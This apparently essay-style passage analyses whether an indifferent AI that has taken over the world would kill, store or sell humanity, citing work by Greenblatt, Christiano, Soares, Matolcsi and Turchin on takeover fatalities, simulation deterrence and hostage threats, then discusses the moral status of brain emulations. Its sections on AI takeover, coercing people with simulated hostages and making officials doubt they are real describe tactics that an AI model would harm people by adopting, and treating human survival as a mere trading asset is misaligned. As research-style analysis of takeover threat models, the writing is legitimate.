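An optimizer has to run an emulated person to get work or information out of them, but to sell them it only has to keep the scan or the preserved brain until a buyer appears. It might therefore store people it has no other use for.

The argument has three premises. Storing people takes very few resources compared with everything the agent will eventually control. Somebody the agent later meets or bargains with might trade something the agent wants, such as matter for paperclips, for human minds. And once a brain is gone, nobody can rebuild the person. If these hold, a patient agent would keep people even if it thought a trade unlikely, because it could always discard them later.

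Turchin wrote *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) mainly for hostile AIs to read. He suggests that an AI keep some humans as an asset, so that it can trade information about them with alien AIs or sell them to a benevolent one. If it has to kill everybody, he asks it to do so reversibly, by freezing their brains or by scanning them and storing the scans almost forever.

In the simplest case, the agent meets an alien civilization in space and trades it the scans for matter or energy.

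The paperclip machine might also bargain with people it can never contact. Suppose that many versions of history are equally real, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and that in some of them people built an AI that shares their values. Those people might make paperclips in their world if they predicted that the machine would spare humans in its own. Each side would have to predict the other's actions without communicating. This is called acausal trade, because neither side can cause the other to do anything.

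The agent might also suspect that its world is a simulation built to test it. It would then keep people in case the tester rewarded it for doing so. In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed using this suspicion to restrain a hostile AI, and in 2024 David Matolcsi worked out a more generous version.

An archive suits the alien buyer best, because the agent can deliver a scan. The distant survivors and the tester would reward the agent for how it treats people, and they might not count freezing everyone as good treatment.

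### What it costs to keep people

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written by Ryan Greenblatt in 2025 for the AI safety organization Redwood Research, quantifies the first premise. Greenblatt imagines that AIs acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. Their industry would then kill everyone as a side effect, perhaps by boiling the oceans, unless the AIs had some motive to prevent it. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would take well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

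Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that such a takeover leads to human extinction, and expects about half of all living people to die. The extinction estimate is the sum of roughly 15% from industrial expansion, 4% from AIs that actively want to kill people, and 5% from the takeover itself. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

Greenblatt's figures don't transfer directly to the paperclip machine. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, but this includes AIs that care about people a little. The paperclip machine doesn't care about them at all, so it would need an outside buyer to give it a reason to keep them, and Greenblatt gives no separate estimate for that. He also counts an upload as a death if the person would object to it on reflection. By that definition, an optimizer that scanned and stored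 everyone against their will could cause an extinction. His 75% chance of avoiding extinction is therefore not an estimate of the chance that people would be stored.

Paul Christiano had made a similar estimate two years earlier in an exchange with Nate Soares. Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an indifferent AI would burn the biosphere for energy, or let it freeze when it enclosed the sun to collect its light. Christiano replied that killing people would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and he thought human societies would gladly spend much more than that on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, not 99%.

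Soares answered that his post was about an AI that did not care about people at all. He accepted that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. But he expected an AI that cared slightly about something resembling humans to build improved imitations of people instead of keeping the originals.

Christiano was mostly discussing AIs that might care a little about people, so his reply has limited relevance to the paperclip machine. But it does show that the resources gained from human bodies are a poor reason to destroy them. Turchin reaches the same conclusion by estimating the mass needed to house everyone in space stations instead. He allows 10 tonnes of station per person, or about 100 billion tonnes in total, which is roughly one part in 60 billion of the Earth's mass.

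An archive would weigh far less. Turchin thinks a few milligrams of advanced computing material could hold exabytes of data. At one exabyte per milligram, the 25 yottabytes needed to record everyone's neurons and synapses would weigh 25 kilograms.

But if keeping people alive takes so few resources, the agent may not need an archive. Greenblatt points out that an AI could destroy the biosphere and still keep humans in a shelter using less than a billionth of its resources. People in the shelter could have children, and the agent could scan them whenever a buyer asked. On his figures, an archive is the better choice only if the agent expects to receive between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources in return, or if the buyer would give about as much for a scan as for a living person.

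Living people are also harder to control than people in storage. Soares warns that people who built one superintelligence could build another, and asks why the first would leave "clever antagonists" behind it. A commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards for every human would use a negligible share of the agent's resources. That seems right for an agent that already runs the planet, but it wouldn't need to guard people in storage.

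### Why a buyer would want these people

Soares doubts that a sale to aliens is likely, because it is such a specific outcome. The agent would have to keep the scans, meet aliens, find some who want humans and agree on a price. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, takes the same view and compares hoping for such "niche scenarios" to drinking poison because a doctor might invent a miracle cure. Soares adds that most versions of the sale involve something people would ordinarily call death.

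These are good reasons for people not to rely on being sold. They are weaker evidence of what the optimizer would do, because whether the stored people count as dead doesn't matter to its goal, and a sale doesn't have to be likely for storage to be worthwhile. If a sale depended on five independent conditions, each with an even chance of being met, it would still have about a 3% chance of happening.

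A more serious problem is that buyers may offer little for human scans. In Soares's view, a sufficiently capable AI stops trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. The same reasoning applies to a buyer, since any civilization able to run a human scan could probably design happier, more useful or more interesting minds and run them on the same computers.

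A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that kind aliens would have to be sad about the loss of humans in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. He gave a probability of 5–10% to all the reasons involving aliens combined, and 1% to trade with surviving humans in other versions of history.

Some buyers might still want the originals. A firefighter who rescues a child doesn't consider whether the same money could have created a happier one, and aliens with similar morals might feel that way about people in storage. Alien historians might also want real humans, because they couldn't learn what happened on Earth from an invented species. But historians would probably be satisfied with a few thousand people, so the case for keeping everybody depends almost entirely on rescuers, who might pay for each person saved.

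Buyers would need some way to check that the stored minds came from real people. The paperclip machine could invent eight billion plausible people with consistent memories of one another, and a buyer who suspected this would offer less. Preserved brains would be harder to fake than digital files, though perhaps not much harder for a machine that can build anything.

The optimizer would sell to whoever paid most, and not every buyer would be a rescuer. Soares, commenting on Matolcsi's proposal, raises the possibility that aliens would buy human minds and alter them to suit their own purposes.

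### When the archive is worth keeping

Let *p* be the chance of finding a buyer and *V* the price the buyer would pay. Let *D* be what the agent loses through any delay that keeping people causes, and *S* the resources it uses to preserve and store them. The archive is worth keeping if

*pV > D + S*.

For an agent that means to colonize the universe, *D* could be far larger than *S*. The universe is expanding, so the later the agent sets out from Earth, the fewer galaxies it can reach. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi 2024) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. This implies about 15 billion reachable galaxies. The table shows how much a buyer would have to offer if the agent thought it had a 1% chance of finding one.

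| Delay caused by keeping people | Galaxies lost | Lowest price worth waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.016 | 1.6 galaxies |
| 1 month | 0.25 | 25 galaxies |
| 1 year | 3 | 300 galaxies |
| 131,000 years | 393,000 | 39 million galaxies |

A delay of about two days would lose about a trillionth of the reachable universe, which matches Greenblatt's figure. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, that is about 1.5 billion stars. An agent that cared about people even slightly might accept that loss, but the paperclip machine values every additional clip equally, so it would want full compensation.

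Aliens close enough to be likely buyers are also close enough to be rivals. They might be expanding towards Earth and claiming galaxies that the agent would otherwise have reached first, so the agent would lose more by delaying. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, and that in the worst case the agent would lose one part in 100 million of its resources for a year's delay, which is 50 times the figure in the table.

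The optimizer could avoid most of the delay. As Matolcsi notes, it might build its first factories on Mars, or spend a long time thinking before it launched anything. It could also keep only a small archive. A thousand preserved brains would take up little more than a cubic metre, and the optimizer could collect them while building its first rockets. Even a very small chance of a sale would justify keeping them. It could copy the scans and sell the same thousand people to every buyer it met, so it would have even less reason to keep the other eight billion.

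Greenblatt's figure of a trillionth depends on the agent being able to turn people into uploads extremely quickly. With the fast version of expansion microscopy, which nobody has built, scanning one brain takes 16,000 microscope-years. To scan everyone in two days, the agent would need almost three million microscopes per person. With a billion microscopes in total, it would have to wait 131,000 years for the scans to finish, as the last row of the table shows. A sensible agent would instead preserve the brains and begin its own expansion. It could scan the brains after it found a buyer, or sell them and let the buyer do the scanning.

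Impatience can also make the archive worthless to the agent. Greenblatt considers an AI that would lose more than one part in a million of what it values by waiting a month, and notes that such an AI might not wait for people's sake. If the agent and aliens 100 million light years away both began expanding now at almost the speed of light, they would meet in about 50 million years. An agent that valued everything one part in a million less for each month it had to wait would value a payment at that meeting at about 10^-261 of its full worth, so no buyer could offer enough. The paperclip machine has no reason to prefer earlier payment if it cares only about the final number of clips.

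Competition between AIs has a similar effect. Christiano thought this was the most likely reason people would die after a takeover. A delay of a few days hardly changes how much AIs can reach as a group, but it can greatly change each one's share. Suppose two machines were racing to seize the asteroids, and a two-day lead was worth 1% of everything they would ever own. A machine that stopped for two days to preserve people would then lose ten billion times Greenblatt's trillionth. The rivals could agree to stop together, but each would need to trust the other.

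### In case someone is testing the agent

In Nelson's original proposal, as Turchin describes it, someone publicly promises that if people ever build a friendly AI, they will use it to simulate the hostile AI that might have arisen instead. The simulated AI will have the same evidence as a real one, and its makers will switch it off if it destroys humanity. A real hostile AI that read the promise would have to consider that it might be the simulated one.

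Matolcsi relies mainly on rewards. He wants a successful human civilization to run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. An AI that takes over one of these societies can earn ten real planets by changing its own code so that it never harms the people on the simulated Earth and leaves them free for at least a billion years. It must do this before it is smart enough to tell whether its world is real. If a real AI would give up one planet by sparing people, the deal is worth accepting whenever it thinks the chance of being in such a test is above one in eleven.

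One planet is probably too low an estimate of what the AI would give up, since a year's delay would lose it three galaxies. Matolcsi accepts this and says the simulators should offer the AI clearly more than it gives up. He thinks enough people would contribute to raise one ten-millionth of a successful civilization's resources, or about 1,500 galaxies, to be shared among all the AIs that passed the test.

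Turchin reports Donald Hobson's objection that an AI valuing only the real world will act as if its world is real, because nothing it does in a simulation counts. Matolcsi's proposal handles this objection well, since the simulators offer planets outside the simulation as rewards. Nelson's threat to switch off the copy would work on such an AI only if it cares about what happens to the copy.

The AI also has to guess what its testers want. Turchin suggests a 50% chance that the AI is in a simulation, a 10% chance that such a simulation is testing its behaviour, and a 10% chance that such a test is about how it treats its creators. Multiplied together, these give a 0.5% chance, which he compares with the millionth of its resources that he asks it to use for people. The percentages are guesses, and other testers might reward an AI for making paperclips efficiently. Matolcsi replies that descendants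 of humanity are the most obvious candidates to be simulating this moment in history. A young AI that has learned mostly from human writing might plausibly agree, but a more knowledgeable one might think of many other candidates.

Soares thinks the survivors may be too rare to pay. Suppose people would have succeeded only if 75 independent quantum events, each with even odds, had all gone the other way. There would then be one surviving history for every 3.8 × 10^22 lost ones, and the survivors couldn't buy one star for each lost history even if they spent everything. Matolcsi finds this far too pessimistic, because elections, illnesses and births also depend on chance. Soares agreed that 75 such events would very likely have been enough if they had happened 50 years ago. But survivors whose history separated from ours that long ago would have less reason to care about us, and they would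 have many other lost populations to rescue.

The survivors might also change their minds. A commenter pointed out that nobody alive today can bind their descendants to the deal. Matolcsi admits that after a million safe years, even he might think ten planets too many to give up in exchange for one, which is why he wants to commit himself now. Another commenter noted that a victorious AI could run its own simulations, in which it rewarded young AIs for ignoring people. If people had only a small chance of winning to begin with, the AI's simulations could easily outnumber theirs.

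Nelson thought his plan would probably fail. In his blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he says that an AI might destroy the world before it considered whether that world was real, or its makers might program it to believe that its world is real. The AI might also have a basic goal of never letting anyone manipulate it. He still thought the plan might be worth trying because so much was at stake.

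Even if a plan of this kind worked, it would give the agent little reason to build an archive, because Matolcsi offers nothing for unused scans. He would give the AI the full ten planets only if people stayed physically alive and free. It would get two if it killed everyone but ran their uploads in a virtual world, provided that the uploads had experiences like those of living people.

### Hostages and false worlds

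An agent could also threaten to harm simulated people to extract concessions from anyone who wants them protected. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) mentions that a machine might threaten to mistreat simulated minds, or promise to treat them well, to influence others. The machine might also create simulations to make outside observers unsure whether they were simulated themselves.

A hostage is useful only against someone who cares about the hostage and has something the agent wants. Once the paperclip machine controls the Earth, no human has anything to give it, so its only possible targets are outsiders such as aliens. An agent still trying to take control could also target humans. But it might not need to simulate anyone, because a relative watching a screen couldn't easily tell an emulation from a good imitation from a predictive model. The agent would need a real emulation only if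 the target had some way to check whether it was real.

Suppose that creating hostages uses up 5 paperclips and the agent demands something worth 100 paperclips. The threat is worth making if the target has more than a 5% chance of giving in. If the target never gives in, the agent loses 5 paperclips every time it tries. Harming the hostages after a refusal gains it nothing, except perhaps a reputation that makes its next threat more believable. An optimizer that knew its targets would always refuse would therefore have no reason to take hostages.

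Soares expects capable agents to ignore threats for this reason. Matolcsi thinks Soares may be right and has designed his proposal to avoid threatening anyone. Simulated AIs that fail his test lose the planets, but they generally get a computer to keep running on, and he wants them all to end up glad they exist. Turchin instead asks future friendly AIs to punish simulated AIs that don't treat people well. An AI with a policy of ignoring threats might ignore Turchin's request and still accept Matolcsi's offer.

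Refusal doesn't guarantee safety, because the agent may not know that its target will refuse. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes that both sides in a conflict may have chosen the best strategy given what they knew beforehand, even though some agreement would have left both better off. If the agent in the example thought there was a 10% chance that its target would give in, it would expect to gain 5 clips from making the threat, so it would go ahead even if the target was in fact certain to refuse. The hostages might suffer for its mistake. People also find it very hard to refuse when they love the hostage, and an agent that had studied them would know this.

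Greenblatt includes threats among the reasons an AI might deliberately harm people, either for its own purposes or because someone else paid it to. He thinks such motives are unlikely, since it is unclear why anyone would care so much about a powerless group of humans, but he warns that the result would probably be worse than death. An archive increases the danger because a later owner could use the scans in ways the agent that made them never considered.

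A different tactic is to make an observer doubt that they are real. The philosopher Adam Elga described it in a 2004 paper that Nelson later came across. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from his base on the moon when he receives word that a group of philosophers has created an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the base. They will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil can't tell which of the two he is. Elga concludes that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender, though he isn't "entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson suspected that Elga would not surrender if he were in Dr. Evil's place.

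An optimizer could try to convince a human official that it was running a thousand simulations of her, in which case she might conclude that she was almost certainly one of them. But scanning her brain would kill her, so an optimizer with exact copies of her would have no living official left to persuade. The tactic is much easier to use on an AI, because anyone who has its code can copy it and leave the original running.

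To threaten a living person this way, the optimizer would have to build the duplicates from what it could observe about her from outside. They wouldn't need to match her exactly, since she couldn't compare herself with them. She would have to decide whether a program built that way could have experiences. If she was sure it couldn't, she could conclude from having experiences that she was the original.

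## Whether an emulated person has moral status

An optimizer might run emulated people as workers, witnesses or hostages. Whether this would wrong them depends on what gives anyone moral status. In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom (2018) compares a dog with a small pyramid of pebbles. Someone who kicks over the pyramid may wrong the person who built it, but not the pyramid, which has no feelings, preferences or well-being. Kicking the dog for no good reason is wrong even if its owner agrees to it.

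### What could give an emulation moral status

Many philosophers think a dog matters morally because it can suffer and enjoy things. On this view, an emulation's moral status depends on whether it is conscious, meaning that being that emulation feels like something. Putting it in a simulated fire harms nobody if it feels nothing, even if it screams, but is as bad as a real fire if it feels what the original person would feel. An emulation without update rules, which forgets every conversation, could still matter because it could still be in pain.

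Others think that having interests is enough for moral status. An emulated novelist would try to finish her book and would object if someone stopped her. If a desire is a state that steers a system towards some outcome, a working emulation must have desires, because it copies the states that steer the original. It would then have moral status even if it felt nothing. But by the same reasoning, the paperclip machine would have desires and moral status too. People who reject that conclusion usually say that a desire counts only if its owner can feel, which makes moral status depend on consciousness again. Bostrom says it isn't obvious that beings without feelings have no moral claims.

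On a third view, which goes back to Kant, rational agents have moral status because they can weigh reasons and choose their aims. A faithful emulation would reason as well as the original, so it would probably qualify. A newborn would not qualify, so few people accept rational agency as the only basis for moral status.

An emulation could have feelings before it can think coherently. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her processing is so disordered that she hardly has beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis, in which she plausibly has sensations and emotions. She becomes coherent only after another million years or so. If suffering is what matters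 morally, the company could wrong Emma long before she could do useful work or complain. An optimizer that tuned its first emulations by trial and error might wrong them in the same way.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that an emulation would be conscious comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he argues that any two systems with the same functional organization, at a fine enough level of detail, have the same experiences. A system's functional organization is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. A description of it lists the parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on earlier states and on outside input, but not what the parts are made of. Sandberg and Bostrom's formal test for an emulation similarly requires the copy to follow the same rule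 as the brain from one state to the next.

Chalmers argues by contradiction, starting from the assumption that a robot with silicon chips organized exactly like his neurons feels nothing. He then imagines that a surgeon replaces his neurons with chips, one by one. Each chip takes in the electrical and chemical signals that the neuron would have received, calculates the neuron's response and sends out the signals that the neuron would have sent. His behaviour never changes, because each part affects the others as before. By the end, his brain is the same as the robot's.

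Chalmers imagines being at a noisy basketball game with a throbbing headache. His experiences are vivid before a surgeon replaces his neurons with chips, and if the resulting robot feels nothing, they are gone by the end. If they vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would remove them, and the surgeon could turn his experience off and on by swapping that neuron and its chip. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely, because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.

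The alternative is that his experiences fade. Chalmers calls the person halfway through the series Joe. Joe praises the players' bright red uniforms while seeing a washed-out pink, and complains of a throbbing headache while feeling a slight twinge. He is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences and has no way to find out. Chalmers thinks it is much more likely that the experiences never fade, which would mean the robot is conscious.

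This shows at most that the robot feels something. It might still see blue where Chalmers sees red. To rule that out, he imagines a series of brains running from his own to the robot's. If the robot did see blue, two brains somewhere in the series would differ in no more than a tenth of their parts and yet have noticeably different experiences. A surgeon gives the owner of one of these brains a backup circuit, which copies the differing part of the other brain, and a switch between the two circuits. Each flip of the switch would change red to blue or back "before my eyes", but the person would notice nothing, because the organization of the brain stays the same. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case. He adds that the molecules in everyone's brain are always changing, so if such details affected experience, the colours we see might be switching all the time.

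The argument requires only that the intermediate cases be possible, not that anyone undergo this surgery, so it could apply to a scan of a dead brain. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) treats gradual replacement and scanning as two routes to a nonbiological mind.

So far the argument covers only chips that each replace one neuron. In the emulation described earlier, each chip runs a program that updates about 4.3 million neurons by changing numbers in its memory. Chalmers extends the argument to programs by imagining another series of replacements. A tiny person takes over the work of each neuron. Fewer and fewer people then do this work, keeping written records of every neuron's state, until one person does it all. Chalmers says the experiences remain if the marks on paper still affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons did. In his view, the experiences belong to the whole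 system, and the person doing the writing doesn't feel them.

### Where critics attack the argument

John Searle, a philosopher who denied that running a program could be enough for a mind, imagined a patient going blind as surgeons replace his neurons with chips. The patient wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be this new, horrified thought, because the remaining neurons fire exactly as they would have done without the surgery, and the chips do what the missing neurons would have done. This is a good reply to anyone who believes that thoughts depend on what happens in the brain.

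The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, reports Ned Block's objection that Chalmers's argument begs the question. If experience depends on living tissue, replacing the tissue will alter the experience, and the patient might not notice, because people can fail to notice changes in what they experience. But people usually miss such changes when their attention is elsewhere, and Chalmers's patient is paying full attention. Block's point still shows that the argument rests on a judgement about what is plausible. Chalmers acknowledges this and doesn't call the argument a proof.

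There may also be a way to reject his conclusion without accepting that experience fades. Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* proposes one, but it assumes that conscious brain activity has a particular holistic structure. Mogensen calls the need for this assumption the greatest weakness of his reply.

Other critics doubt that a chip could do a neuron's job. Seth cites Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine details of timing would make a partly silicon brain work differently. Seth also cites Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide. This chemical messenger passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism, and a chip would have to fire at the same moments even though it doesn't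 need that protection.

Chalmers replies that his principle applies only to systems with the same organization. If silicon can't have that organization, the principle is still true but doesn't apply to silicon. This makes it less useful for judging a real emulation, which would only approximate the brain. The approximation may not matter much if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, since nobody thinks that ordinary noise makes people unconscious. The principle would give much weaker support for consciousness in an emulation that omitted nitric oxide or deleted 90% of its synapses to save memory.

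### Reasons to think an emulation would feel nothing

Searle thought that simulating a mind doesn't by itself create one, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. In his view, a brain produces consciousness through its physical powers, as a stomach digests through its own. A program manipulates symbols by formal rules, and running it gives a computer no physical powers beyond those its circuits already have. A program could describe every step of digestion without digesting any food, so a program that describes every step of a thought need not produce a thinker.

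Anil Seth points out that a simulated storm doesn't get anything wet. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, posted on LessWrong, replies that a simulated calculator really does add, because simulating a computation is the same as doing it. Both examples are correct, so they can't show whether consciousness is more like a storm or more like addition. Seth makes a similar point when he says that a simulation is guaranteed to be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness. The storm example is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks emulations must obviously be conscious, but it gives little reason to think that they aren't.

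The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a more specific reason. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. A camera sensor may have a million light detectors, but cutting it in half would leave each half working as before, so it has almost no integration. The test applies to the physical machine, whatever program it runs. Each transistor in an ordinary processor interacts directly with only a few others, so supporters of the theory conclude that an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even while perfectly emulating a person. Hardware with a physical part for each neuron, connected as the neurons are, might have a great deal.

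A supporter of integrated information theory could therefore accept chips that replace neurons one for one, but reject Chalmers's later step, in which a single worker takes over the jobs of all the chips. If the theory is right, an optimizer that redesigned its chips to run emulations faster might also make the emulations able to suffer. However, the theory implies that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could be more conscious than a human. Tononi accepts this, but many critics see it as a reason to reject the theory.

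Seth argues in a 2025 paper that consciousness is a property of living things, though not necessarily of all of them. He contrasts brains with computers, which engineers design so that the same program gives the same result on any suitable machine. This takes energy because the hardware must keep correcting errors. Brains use very little energy, so Seth doubts that they compute this way. He argues that nobody can cleanly separate a brain's program from the tissue that runs it.

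Seth's positive case starts from the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about what causes its sensory signals. The brain also makes guesses about the state of its own body, and Seth thinks emotions and moods come from these. The main purpose of these guesses is to keep the body within the limits it needs to survive, which could explain why emotions and moods feel good or bad. Staying alive also depends on cells constantly rebuilding their own parts, which a computer doesn't do. Seth concludes that experience may depend on the whole process of staying alive, down to the chemistry of living matter.

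An emulation could include much of that process. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* summarizes Seth's later view that a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism. But a simulated metabolism wouldn't keep anything alive, so on Seth's view the emulation might still not be conscious. Seth says conscious machines become more plausible as they become more like brains or living things, which makes an emulation a better candidate than a chatbot. In his paper, he offers reasons for doubt but doesn't claim to show that a conscious machine is impossible.

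Seth may well be right that brains evolved feelings to keep bodies alive, but it doesn't follow that only living things can have feelings. Nitric oxide and protective firing show that an emulation may need more detail than its builders hoped, which would make it more expensive, but not that a fully detailed emulation would feel nothing. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material and expresses doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

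Philosophers remain divided over whether emulations would be conscious. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which Chalmers ran with David Bourget, 33% of those who answered the question on consciousness accepted or leaned towards functionalism, the family of views most favourable to emulations. Functionalism was the most popular option, followed by dualism with 22%. When asked which kinds of beings include some that are conscious, 39% chose future AI systems and 3% chose current ones. The survey also asked what would happen to someone whose brain was replaced by a digital emulation, and 54% thought the person would die, while 27% thought the person would survive. That question concerns personal identity, and an emulation could be conscious without being the same person. These figures make it hard to dismiss either answer, though none of them is a probability that emulations are conscious.

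### Two answers that set consciousness aside

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) wants a moral rule that people can apply without solving the problem of consciousness. He opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, except perhaps by their owner. He considers the destruction worse if what is lost was more valuable, took longer to create or is harder to replace. The rule covers murder, the extinction of a species and the burning of the Library of Alexandria. It also gives an emulation with a backup a different status from one without, because deleting an emulation loses little if someone can restore it.

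Aaronson thinks living people might have a special status for the same reason. Under quantum mechanics, an unknown quantum state can't be copied exactly. If people's choices depend on such states in their brains, no scan could capture everything that matters, and every person is irreplaceable. Whether choices depend on them is an open scientific question, and Aaronson is sceptical of his own proposal. If they don't, a living person with a good enough backup would be in the same position as an emulation with one.

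Aaronson's rule accounts well for the wrong of destroying an emulation but poorly for the wrong of making it suffer. An operator who tortured an emulation for an hour and then restored it from a backup would have destroyed almost nothing. Aaronson also explains the wrong of deleting a unique emulation mainly by what the rest of society loses, but no society would be left after the paperclip machine had killed everyone. The rule gives a reason to preserve minds but doesn't show that they matter for their own sake.

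In *Law without law*, the physicist Markus Müller (2019) starts with an observer's state, a string of bits containing everything the observer remembers and perceives, whereas most physics starts with a world and explains what observers in it will see. He assumes that this state alone fixes the chances of what the observer experiences next, and that more compressible futures are more likely. On this theory, an observer is the abstract string and not an object in the world, so starting a simulation doesn't bring an observer into existence, and stopping it doesn't kill one.

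Whether simulating a being causes suffering is a separate question from whether that being has moral status. Müller imagines a simulated guinea pig called Alice, who is happily eating cabbage in state *x* and would be in pain in a later state *y*. The simulation gives some probability that she moves from *x* to *y*, but the moral question is how likely she herself is to experience *y*, and whether running the simulation makes that more likely.

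Müller thinks an emulated person, Alice, has no moral status in a closed simulation, which takes in no information from outside. While Alice's history is short and simple, events in the simulation may have little connection with what she will experience. Later the two will match closely, but only because the simulated world already exists as a mathematical process, whether or not anyone runs it. Müller compares running the simulation to watching a documentary about a war, which doesn't harm the soldiers. If the programmers intervene or talk to Alice, the simulation is open. Their choices then affect what she will experience, and torturing her is a real mind crime.

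Even if this theory is right, Müller's exemption for closed simulations probably would not cover scanned people. An optimizer would have to give its emulated workers tasks and ask its witnesses questions, so those simulations would be open. A simulated history could run without interference, but if its inhabitants came from scans, their starting states would contain a lot of information about the outside world. Müller's argument that a closed simulation does no harm depends on the simulation being a simple process, and petabytes of data from real brains are not simple.

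There is also little evidence that it is safe to rely on the exemption and let someone torture a simulated person in a closed box. Müller presents his theory as an incomplete proof of principle. Its present version can't deal with forgetting, and he says it makes no direct claims about consciousness. He hopes that successful predictions in ordinary physics would make its stranger claims more credible, but so far it has only recovered some general features of the world that physicists already knew.

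### What an emulation's own word is worth

An emulated person could tell people that she was conscious. A language model can say the same, but its statement is poor evidence because it learned to write from text by people who describe their feelings, and it could produce the same words whether or not it had any feelings. Seth warns that people tend to overestimate how likely such systems are to be conscious because they associate fluent language with consciousness.

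When a living person says that her tooth hurts, the words come from a chain of events in her brain. A faithful emulation would reproduce that chain, including whatever makes people believe they have experiences. Suppose she has always seen Tuesdays as green and has never told anyone. Her emulation should report this when asked about Tuesdays, while a language model trained on her letters would have no basis for doing so. A correct answer would show that the emulation had copied part of her private mental life, or at least the brain processes behind it.

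The report still wouldn't show that the emulation sees green. An emulation that felt nothing would give the same report, because it would have the same organization as one that felt everything. Chalmers admits that in his own experiment with the switch, he would predictably say that his experience had stayed the same, and that this would not be proof. Müller likewise says that asking a simulated mind can't settle whether it has an inner life. Someone who already doubts that silicon can feel has no reason to change their mind when a silicon brain says that it can.

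Doubting that an emulation feels pain, though, makes it harder to say what pain does in living people. If a copy of the brain's processes can produce every word people say about pain without any pain, then those processes are also enough to explain why living people talk about it, and pain itself would seem to add nothing to the explanation. Searle and Seth could answer that the same words can have different causes, and that living tissue produces them through real feeling while the computer only represents the process. That position is consistent, but it implies that a good enough simulation could reproduce every effect of experience on behaviour without having any experience.

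The evidence also depends on how accurate the copy is. If engineers can't read every parameter from a scan, they will have to fit some to behaviour. If they adjust an emulation until it talks normally about its feelings, its testimony starts to have the same weakness as a language model's. An owner could also edit an emulation to deny that it was suffering, so an edited emulation's denial shouldn't reassure anyone.

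### Acting without knowing

Bostrom imagines two pest exterminators about to fill a sealed building with poison gas. One hears what might be knocking from inside. The other says they should go ahead because it could be the wind. Their uncertainty is a reason to check first. Bradley and Saad hold more generally that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests.

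Suppose an operator plans a painful ten-minute experiment on an emulated person and thinks there is a 1% chance that emulations are conscious. To estimate how often the person gives in, the operator will run the experiment 100,000 times from slightly different starting conditions. If each run counts separately, the expected harm is

*100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000*

times the harm of doing the experiment once to a living person. The runs would contain about 1.9 years of experience in total, so the operator should expect to cause about a week of pain.

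The runs are either all conscious or all unconscious, so there is a 99% chance that the operator hurts nobody and a 1% chance that the operator causes nearly two years of pain. Someone who especially wants to avoid moral disasters might judge this worse than causing one week of pain for certain, even though the average amount of pain is about the same.

The operator can reduce the expected harm without knowing whether emulations are conscious. Bostrom suggests adapting three rules from animal research: replace the subjects where possible, use fewer of them, and make the procedure less painful. Doing 1,000 runs instead of 100,000 would make the estimate less precise but reduce the expected harm by 99%. A predictive model might produce the estimate without any emulation, provided that the model isn't itself a person.

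The objection to this reasoning is that large enough numbers can make almost any probability decisive. If the chance of consciousness were one in a trillion, 10^15 runs would give the same expected harm as the example above. Nobody can tell whether a probability that small should be a thousand times smaller, so the answer would depend on a guess. Seth describes an argument by Derek Shiller that, if functionalism puts no limits on what counts as a part, even a bucket of water might briefly share the organization of a brain. Someone who gave that idea any probability and counted every bucket could end up giving more moral weight to water than to people.

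The same expected-value calculation applies to pleasure. At a 1% chance of consciousness, a hundred happy emulations would count for as much as one equally happy living person. If emulations became cheap enough, a government that followed the calculation might close its hospitals to pay for more emulations. Most people would reject that conclusion, which is a good reason not to rely on expected value alone.

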